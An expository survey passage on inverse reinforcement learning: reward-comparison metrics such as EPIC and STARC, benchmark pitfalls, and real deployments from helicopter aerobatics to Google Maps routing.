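The case for inverse reinforcement learning begins with the fact that rewards are always limited in practice. In an example from Li and colleagues, a model considers three answers equally likely, and the only demonstration gives the third. Fine-tuning raises that answer's probability to 100 percent. If rewards must lie between 0 and 2τ, its probability rises to 79 percent and the other two keep 11 percent each, which is more sensible after a single example. A reward can also score answers that no demonstration contains, so the model can train on new attempts. This helps most when judging an answer is easier than writing one,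 as in Countdown, or when the demonstrations leave out the reasoning.

RARO is the best evidence that a learned reward can improve on ordinary fine-tuning, because fine-tuning has no good way to supply the missing reasoning. The evidence is weaker for chat models that already have good demonstrations. A learned reward helps in some tests, but the gains vary with the model and the features, and may come partly from the extra sampling or from a larger model's scores.

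Whether frontier developers use IRL depends on the definition. Sun and van der Schaar's survey counts learning a reward from comparisons as IRL, and Zeng (2025), in *Aligning Human and AI Systems*, calls RLHF a key step behind ChatGPT. A narrower definition covers only learning a reward from demonstrations. Google DeepMind has studied this in experiments with PaLM 2, but the papers on IQ-Learn, SPIN, AIHF, RARO and PARED report no use in training a released frontier model.

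## How recovered rewards are tested, and the benchmark record

Most of the scores so far measure a policy that was trained alongside the reward. A high score shows that the learner imitates well, which may be enough for someone who only wants the job done. An economist also needs to know whether the reward predicts choices that weren't used to fit it. An engineer with a new robot needs to know how a new agent behaves after training on the finished reward in a different environment. These tests can give different results. In the almond-pouring experiment, the learned controller usually worked, but retraining on the finished cost usually failed. Theorists also separate these questions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one measure for the distance between the learner's and the demonstrator's trajectories and another for the error in the reward's parameters.

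### Policy loss and held-out likelihood

Policy loss measures how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best achievable. Papers often report a normalized score instead, with 0 for random behavior and 1 for the demonstrator. Both measures require the true reward, so they work only in benchmarks where the experimenters defined it.

Held-out log-likelihood requires only recorded behavior. The analyst sets some demonstrations aside, fits the reward to the rest, and averages log π(a | s) over the held-out choices. If the driver with two routes makes ten more trips and again takes B on eight, the fitted model's average is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip.

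However, a behavioral clone that has learned only "take B 80 percent of the time" also scores −0.50. Both earlier fits, h = 3.39 with τ = 1 and h = 2.69 with τ = 0.5, get the same score, although they make very different predictions for the road with three hills. Holding out whole situations, such as all the trips on that road, is therefore more informative than holding out random trips.

Chen and colleagues use the identity that, under softmax choice, the log-likelihood equals the demonstrator's expected reward minus the soft value of the starting state, both computed with the inferred reward. Because the true reward does not appear in this identity, a good likelihood doesn't guarantee a small policy loss.

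### Comparing rewards without training a policy

The usual test of a reward is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method and describes two ways it misleads. A good reward fails the test if the reinforcement learning algorithm can't optimize it, and a bad reward can pass if the test doesn't expose its errors. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C second. The agent correctly goes to A when it can, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst option.

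They proposed measuring the distance between two rewards directly, with a method called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison):

1. Remove any potential shaping by replacing each reward R(s,a,s') with
 R(s,a,s') + E[ γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S') ],
 where S, A and S' are a state, an action and a next state drawn independently.
2. Choose a set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and compute the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over it.
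3. Report √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

The first step works because raising the potential of s by 1 lowers every reward for leaving s by 1, and subtracting the average of those rewards cancels the change. The other terms cancel changes in the potential of s' and added constants. Correlation does not depend on scale, so tripling every reward does not change the distance.

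The cat can sit in the kitchen or at the window, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. One reward function gives 1 for every hour that ends at the window. The other gives 10 for moving to the window, −10 for leaving it, and 0 for staying in either place.

| Move | First reward | Second reward | Either one after step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to kitchen | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Kitchen to window | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
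| Window to kitchen | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Window to window | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under the second reward, moves from the kitchen average 5, moves from the window average −5, and all moves average 0. The reward for staying at the window therefore becomes 0 + 0.9 × (−5) − (−5) − 0 = 0.5, the same as under the first reward. The EPIC distance is zero, but it would be 0.38 without step 1.

Gleave and colleagues proved that optimizing the wrong reward causes a policy loss of at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ). Here D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward, and K is larger when the coverage distribution misses transitions that the policies use. The bound is very loose. Even for the cat, with every transition equally likely, ‖R‖D can be multiplied by 1,280.

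They also tested learned rewards in the maze that Fu and colleagues used for adversarial IRL (AIRL). The last three columns give true scores.

| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Policy trained alongside it | New policy, same maze | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.03 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.06 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
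| AIRL, state-only | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The policies AIRL learned alongside its rewards did about as well as one trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on its final rewards failed even in the unchanged maze. Fu and colleagues had reported a score of −8.8 for a state-only reward after the wall moved, so AIRL's success at transfer seems to depend heavily on the details of training. The two rewards that did well were learned from labels and comparisons derived from the true reward, which provide more information than demonstrations.

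EPIC can fail to detect an error outside the transitions used to compute it. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that is correct everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.02 on transitions from a random policy and practically zero on transitions from an expert, but 0.40 on transitions from a mixture of the two policies, which sometimes got around the wall and then wandered.

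Coverage can also be too broad. Because step 1 draws states independently, a neural network has to score impossible transitions, such as a car crossing town in one second. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticizes EPIC for evaluating rewards on such transitions, which lie outside their training data, and proposes a distance that accounts for the dynamics.

### STARC

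Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, pointed out another difference between rewards that EPIC should ignore but doesn't. A lottery ticket that pays 10 or 0 with equal probability is worth the same on average as a payment of 5, so exchanging one for the other never changes which policy is better. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) removes this difference along with shaping. One version replaces the reward with

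E[ R(s,a,S') + γV^π(S') ] − V^π(s),

where π is any fixed policy, such as random behavior, and S' now follows the real dynamics. This is the advantage of taking action a once instead of following π. The method then divides each result by its overall size and measures the distance between them.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also proved that, with finitely many states and actions, the worst-case policy loss lies between two constant multiples of the distance. They measure this loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. It covers any switch to a policy that scores at least as high under the learned reward, not only a switch to the optimal one. EPIC provides no such guarantee. Any other distance with both bounds can differ from STARC only by constant factors.

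On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random MDPs, STARC distances had a correlation of 0.856 with actual policy loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC distances. Estimates are much noisier in continuous environments. For a simulated arm, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, although the correct distance is zero. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated true reward, so the rewards were still in a sensible order.

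Because STARC distances depend on the dynamics, a distance computed under one set of dynamics can miss errors that matter under another. In the bridge example from the first section, the faulty reward for turning toward the bridge has a STARC distance of zero from the true reward under the old dynamics, yet a machine using it may circle forever once the bridge closes. Skalse and colleagues recommend computing the distance with the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be used. Testers must then know those dynamics, in addition to the true reward, which they need for any comparison with it.

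### When the episode length gives away the answer

In many standard benchmarks, an episode ends as soon as the simulated robot falls over. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed how much this helps GAIL. GAIL's reward, −log of the estimated probability that a step came from the learner, is always positive. They fixed that probability at 0.5, so every step earned 0.69 whatever the agent did. Without seeing any demonstrations, the agent learned to stay upright on Hopper and scored about 1,000, which was a third of the demonstrator's score and more than behavioral cloning achieved.

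The same bias is harmful when the task is to finish quickly. Suppose a demonstrator goes from a first room to a second and then to the exit. A learner that returns to the first room once before leaving makes the first move twice. The best discriminator then gives that move a reward of 0.69, the step back 0, and the final move 1.10. With γ = 0.99, the detour earns 2.44 in total and the direct path 1.78, so training encourages the learner to keep circling. A reward that is always negative has the opposite effect and can make falling over immediately the best plan.

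Kostrikov and colleagues learn a reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of implicitly setting it to zero. In a reaching task with 600 human demonstrations, a robot arm failed completely without this change and learned quickly with it.

Another remedy is to change the benchmark. The documentation for the imitation library warns that an algorithm can solve CartPole, a popular balancing task, by learning only the sign of the reward. The seals benchmark suite removes such shortcuts, including episode endings that reveal information about the reward.

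### Tuning, normalization and human data

Researchers usually choose learning rates and other settings for imitation learning by checking which ones produce agents that earn the most true reward. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) object that anyone who had this reward could train on it directly and wouldn't need imitation. They propose selection criteria that don't use it, and test them on more than 10,000 agents in nine environments.

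The learned reward is also a poor guide to when to stop training, because the discriminator changes during training. *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024) suggests dividing the learner's score by the demonstrator's score under the same discriminator, so that some of the discriminator's errors cancel.

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks for *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), varying over 50 design choices. Rescaling the observations to a standard range often mattered much more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm, and could help or hurt depending on the task. Starting from a behavioral clone helped little, because the untrained discriminator soon spoiled the policy. Generic techniques against overfitting, such as dropout, often worked about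 as well as ones designed for adversarial training. A paper that changes both the algorithm and its implementation therefore can't show which change produced the gain.

The source of the demonstrations mattered too. AIRL's reward formula worked best with demonstrations from trained agents, while GAIL's worked best with human ones. Including actions in the discriminator's input generally helped with agent demonstrations and hurt with human ones. People pause to think and stop when they consider the job done, while the simulated learner had to continue for exactly 200 steps. Only two tasks used human data, so these specific results may not generalize, but they are a good reason to distrust rankings based only on artificial demonstrators.

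### Training a new agent on the finished reward

*BC-IRL* tests rewards on starting points and goals that the demonstrations don't cover. Its method trains a policy for one step on the current reward, measures how far the policy's actions are from the demonstrator's, and adjusts the reward to shrink that difference. The reward therefore has to guide a policy that is still exploring, whereas the maximum entropy objective mainly trains the reward to separate demonstrated states from others.

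In a simple test, a point had to reach the center of a plane, and the methods learned from four demonstrations that approached it from different directions. AIRL learned an X-shaped reward that was high along the demonstrated paths and low elsewhere. BC-IRL learned a smooth, bowl-shaped reward around the goal. Guided cost learning's own policy ended exactly at the goal, but a new policy trained on its reward from the same starting points ended far away.

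A robot arm then learned from 100 demonstrations to reach goals inside a cube with 0.2-meter sides. The table gives success rates as the region of possible goals grew. The first two methods trained a new policy on the finished reward, while the last two reused their original policy.

| Side of the goal region | New policy, BC-IRL reward | New policy, AIRL reward | Behavioral cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
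| 0.25 m | 100% | 96% | 86% | 88% |
| 0.40 m | 100% | 94% | 56% | 58% |
| 0.55 m | 76% | 34% | 35% | 37% |

At 0.40 meters, both rewards clearly beat copying the behavior, but at 0.55 meters AIRL's reward no longer had an advantage. Part of the gain comes from extra training, because the new policies were also trained in the test region and the reused ones weren't. More training can also make up for a poor reward. In the point task, an agent using AIRL's reward did reach the goal after three times as many training steps. The reward was highest in the right place but gave the agent little guidance on how to get there.

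### Behavioral cloning as the baseline

The 2025 comparison by Chen and colleagues covers 13 methods. The table shows average scores as a percentage of the demonstrator's.

| Task | Cloning | GAIL | HyPE | IQ-Learn | ML-IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 28 | 17 | 47 | 61 | 91 | 101 |
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 11 | 53 | 31 | 97 | 103 |
| Walker | 7 | 75 | 27 | 55 | 87 | 102 |
| Hopper | 28 | 97 | 71 | 94 | 91 | 93 |
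| Humanoid | 8 | 9 | 13 | 34 | 101 | 108 |
| Small ant maze | 25 | 15 | 33 | 11 | 12 | 72 |
| Medium ant maze | 4 | 5 | 11 | 13 | 3 | 35 |
| Turning a pen | 4 | −1 | −82 | −71 | −24 | 24 |

With a single demonstration and plenty of simulated practice, the best IRL methods clearly beat cloning at walking and running. Only PIRO beat cloning on the pen task, although cloning barely turned the pen. In the small maze, cloning beat IQ-Learn and ML-IRL.

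Cloning's weak record is also partly due to how researchers prepare the data. Ho and Ermon kept only every twentieth step of each recording to make their tests harder, and many later researchers did the same. Kostrikov and colleagues note that cloning is competitive with GAIL when the recordings are complete. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned a range of algorithms in one common setup, and their main advice was to consider non-adversarial methods. Someone with ample recordings and no simulator has little reason to start with anything other than cloning.

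A method's scores vary widely between papers. IQ-Learn reached 98 percent of the demonstrator's score on Humanoid in its own paper, but 34 percent in Chen and colleagues' comparison. AIRL scored less than 1 percent on Hopper in the same comparison, while imitation's *Benchmark Summary* gives it a normalized 92 percent on the seals version of the task. Chen and colleagues mostly kept each method's original settings but standardized the batch sizes and training steps, which may have suited some methods better than others.

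Their table also reports results only for the policies trained alongside the rewards. To test transfer, they added wind to a simulated moon landing and trained a new policy on PIRO's reward. They show pictures of individual landings, most of them successful, but give no success rate and don't compare PIRO with another method.

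## Real-world use, from helicopters to route planning

Engineers working outside the laboratory usually let IRL determine only part of what a machine does, because a bad reward that would waste some computing time in a simulator can cause a real machine to crash.

### Helicopter aerobatics

The first well-known case is a radio-controlled helicopter. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues taught it to flip, roll and fly steep sideways circles known as funnels. They used data from a human pilot's flights to model the helicopter's dynamics, and hoped to use the same flights to set the weights on 24 reward features, such as squared position error and squared change in the controls.

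The researchers tried Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm for this, but it proposes new weights in each round, and many of these were unsafe to fly. They chose the weights by hand instead, raising or lowering the ones for the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot. For the flip, they spent about an hour finding weights that worked in simulation. The real helicopter then oscillated, which it never did under the pilot, so they increased the penalty on changes in the controls. In the tail-in funnel, the helicopter completed twelve circuits with a typical position error of 1.5 meters, an accuracy that expert pilots can maintain for one or two circuits at most.

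In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) learned the flight path instead of the reward. The pilot demonstrated each maneuver about ten times, and an algorithm treated the best five or so as noisy copies of one intended path, flown at varying speeds. The reward penalized distance from that path, and a fairly wide range of weights worked. The helicopter flew complete airshows and made safe engine-off landings in all 25 attempts. The pilot agreed that it flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

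Both projects were demonstrations with a research aircraft. They strongly support the claim that a machine can learn aerobatics from a pilot, but they are weak evidence for IRL because people chose the final reward weights in both.

### Off-road driving

Margin-based methods had a larger role in off-road robots. *Learning for Autonomous Navigation* (Bagnell, Bradley and colleagues, 2010) describes Crusher, a vehicle that had to cross rough terrain safely and as fast as possible between waypoints 0.2 to 2 kilometers apart. Its planner needed a cost for every patch of ground. In *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2008) used example paths that people had drawn or driven to learn how to compute these costs from overhead data, such as aerial images.

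People often swing wider around an obstacle than they need to. If all the ground is grass, no positive cost for grass can make the longer path the lowest-cost one, but the learning algorithm keeps lowering the cost of grass anyway. This also spoils what it has learned from better examples. The remedy is to give the terrain on the person's path and the terrain on the planner's path the same total weight, however long each path is. On uniform grass the two then cancel, and the cost of grass doesn't change.

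The method guided a large outdoor robot for more than 300 kilometers, according to the paper's page at Carnegie Mellon University, but Silver and colleagues put the distance at more than 150 kilometers in the conference proceedings. Silver (2010), in *Learning Preference Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots in Complex Domains*, reports that several robots performed better in the field with learned costs, with less work by experts and no hand tuning.

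### Pedestrians and city traffic

Henrik Kretzschmar and colleagues (2016) used feature matching to help a robot move among pedestrians. Their model accounts for whether people pass someone on the left or the right and how their exact paths naturally vary. They demonstrated it on a real robot in an office.

Driving a full-sized car among other cars is riskier, and Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the learned part small. At each moment, the planner from the self-driving company Motional works in three stages:

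1. A hand-written program proposes 50 to 150 trajectories along the route, with accelerations that range from hard braking to a moderate increase in speed.
2. A safety filter imagines that the car follows each trajectory for one second and then brakes, while the other vehicles brake hard. It rejects any trajectory that would bring the car within 1.5 meters of the vehicle ahead.
3. A neural network with about 88,700 parameters scores the remaining trajectories, and the car follows the best one.

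Only the scoring uses IRL. The network learns from the maximum entropy formula, which needs no inner loop here because the sum over paths has at most 150 terms. Training raises the probability of the proposal closest to what the human driver did. The data came from 556 hours of driving in Las Vegas, but the researchers removed lane changes, so the network learned mainly how fast to drive and how much room to leave.

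In simulated replays, the planner stayed about twice as close to the human driver's trajectory as a standard hand-designed model of car following. It also had slightly fewer collisions, but its ride was less comfortable. On the Las Vegas Strip, with an operator ready to take over, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles without the safety filter. The operator intervened twice because of undesired behavior and otherwise only where the rules required it, for example at construction zones. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator intervened only where required. The road trial covered less than 20 miles, which is far too short to measure how often such a car would crash.

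### Scaling up to the world's roads

The 2008 taxi study used data from 25 drivers in one city. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) used a road graph with 200 million states and 110 million training trips from Google navigation users. It combined four techniques to work at this scale.

The first was to divide the world into regions and train a separate reward model for each in parallel. A region can't be smaller than a metropolitan area, because the algorithm has to consider every reasonable route for a trip. Models did worse outside their own region, so the division also let them learn local preferences.

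The second was to compress the graph. When a road segment has only one exit, the driver has no decision to make, so the program merges it with the next segment. It also splits the few junctions that have many exits, because otherwise every junction would take up as much memory as the largest one. Training ran 2.7 times as fast with almost no change in accuracy.

The third was a better starting point for the backward pass. The original maximum entropy algorithm starts with Z = 1 at the destination and 0 everywhere else, so it takes many rounds for information to reach distant roads. Barnes and colleagues first run Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, and set each state's initial Z to exp(reward) for the best path from that state. The correct Z adds up all the paths, so this initial value is too low, but it is much closer than zero. The change made training 16 percent faster.

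Maximum entropy training also tended to become unstable when rewards came close to zero. Long detours then carry little penalty, and there are so many that the sum of their weights can become infinite. If three roads lead onward from every junction, for example, the penalty for each road must exceed log 3 ≈ 1.1 to keep the sum finite.

### RHIP

The fourth technique, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), avoids this problem by treating choices as random only for the next H steps:

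1. Use Dijkstra's algorithm to find the reward of the best path from every state to the destination.
2. Starting from these values, apply the soft Bellman equation H times to get a softmax policy.
3. From each point on a recorded trip, follow this policy for H steps and then take the best path to the destination.
4. Do the same again, but start with the turn the driver actually took. Raise the reward of roads that appear more often in this version than in step 3, and lower the reward of roads that appear less often.

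With H = 0 there is no randomness, and the method becomes maximum margin planning if the reward includes the loss bonus. With H = 1 it becomes Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian model, which applies a softmax to ordinary optimal Q-values. With H = ∞ it becomes maximum entropy IRL. In the earlier example of three equally good paths, two of which share their first road, H = 1 gives the separate path 50 percent of the probability. H = 2 is enough to count both branches, so it gives each path a third.

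Setting H = 10 gave the best results and made training 70 percent faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may also plan this way, comparing nearby options in detail and only roughly estimating the rest of the trip. This is reasonable, but route accuracy alone can't confirm it.

### One task, four families of methods

The study is also a rare comparison of the main classical methods on the same real data. The researchers tested them in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Orlando, with four kinds of reward: a weighted sum of road features, a neural network, and each of these with a separate adjustment for every road segment. The table shows how often the best path under the learned reward exactly matched the driver's route. The fastest route matched 40.3 percent of the time, and the match rate rose to 42.7 percent after engineers added penalties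 for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

| Method | Weighted sum | Network | Weighted sum with segment adjustments | Network with segment adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin planning (LEARCH) | 42.4% | 42.4% | 48.5% | 46.8% |
| Bayesian IRL (MAP) | 45.2% | 46.2% | 49.0% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 45.4% | 49.2% | 50.1% |
| RHIP | 45.5% | 46.3% | 49.3% | 50.3% |

Margin planning with a weighted sum did no better than the engineers' penalties, which fits Fischer's point that margin methods struggle when people take different routes. The three probabilistic methods differ by less than 1 percentage point in every column, while moving from the simplest reward to the richest adds almost 5 points.

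RHIP beats the next-best method by 0.23 points for driving and 0.18 for two-wheelers such as scooters. Barnes and colleagues call both differences statistically significant, but the p-values are 0.051 and 0.122, so neither meets the usual threshold of 0.05. The test may be too strict, because it ignores that all the methods were tested on the same trips. Either way, RHIP's faster training is a better reason to use it than its accuracy.

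Most of the gain comes from the adjustments for individual segments, which are partly corrections to the map. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private because of a gate, so the router sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Drivers took the road anyway because the gate is almost never closed, and the model learned a large positive adjustment for it. That adjustment improves the route but isn't evidence of what drivers like. For the driver with two routes, an adjustment of −3.39 on route A with no penalty for hills would explain the ten trips as well as a hill penalty of h = 3.39 does, but it would predict no reluctance to take a different hilly road.

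The results also show that choosing between models by likelihood can select the worse router. Adding the segment adjustments to maximum entropy IRL with a weighted sum raised its exact matches from 45.2 to 49.2 percent, but lowered the average log probability of the recorded routes from −4.4 to −26.7.

### What Google deployed

The worldwide driving model took 1.4 GPU-years to train. It matched 49.6 percent of routes, compared with 42.8 percent for the engineers' penalties, a relative improvement of 15.9 percent. The 24 percent figure often quoted beside it is for two-wheelers and covers only the metropolitan areas, because Google had no worldwide two-wheeler data. The recorded drivers were using Google's navigation, so some probably took a road because Google had suggested it.

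In *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes reports that the model improved routes for users in live A/B experiments, which give some users a new version and others the old one. Neither publication reports a launch for all users or the size of the benefit to those in the experiments. The evidence therefore shows only that the model was tried in a working product, though none of the other cases here got that far.

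### Why there are so few

The projects suggest several reasons. Training can be expensive, an unfinished reward can be dangerous to test, and an engineer who understands the task may be able to set the weights in an hour. Companies also want to keep the parts of a system that already work. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same pattern in ordinary reinforcement learning, where production systems use it for one narrow component and keep the existing optimizer around it. The survey also notes that many papers claiming "real-world" results report only simulations or tests on past data.

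Robotics has meanwhile moved toward large-scale imitation. Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* describes laboratories that train large models on as many demonstrations as they can collect, then have people correct the robots' mistakes and train on the corrections. Vedder doesn't expect this to make robots reliable enough and argues that the next step is reinforcement learning in simulators built from real scenes. That plan doesn't involve inferring a reward. Reinforcement learning does need a reward, but for many chores a program can check whether the robot succeeded. A learned reward would be more useful where success is a matter of degree, such as when a robot must judge how closely to pass a pedestrian.

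An explicit reward is worth learning in route planning because the rewards for roads stay the same when the destination changes. Google can compute them once, store them, and use a fast search algorithm to find each route. A learned policy would have to run again at every step of every route. Engineers can also inspect the rewards, and Barnes explains that the segments where the learned reward differs most from the old one help them find routes to fix.

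These conditions are uncommon, and there is little sign that IRL has become more widely used. In August 2026, three years after the Google Maps project appeared, Rawat and Rust still described it as the largest published real-world application of IRL. Companies may be using IRL without publishing the results, as Google could have done with its router.
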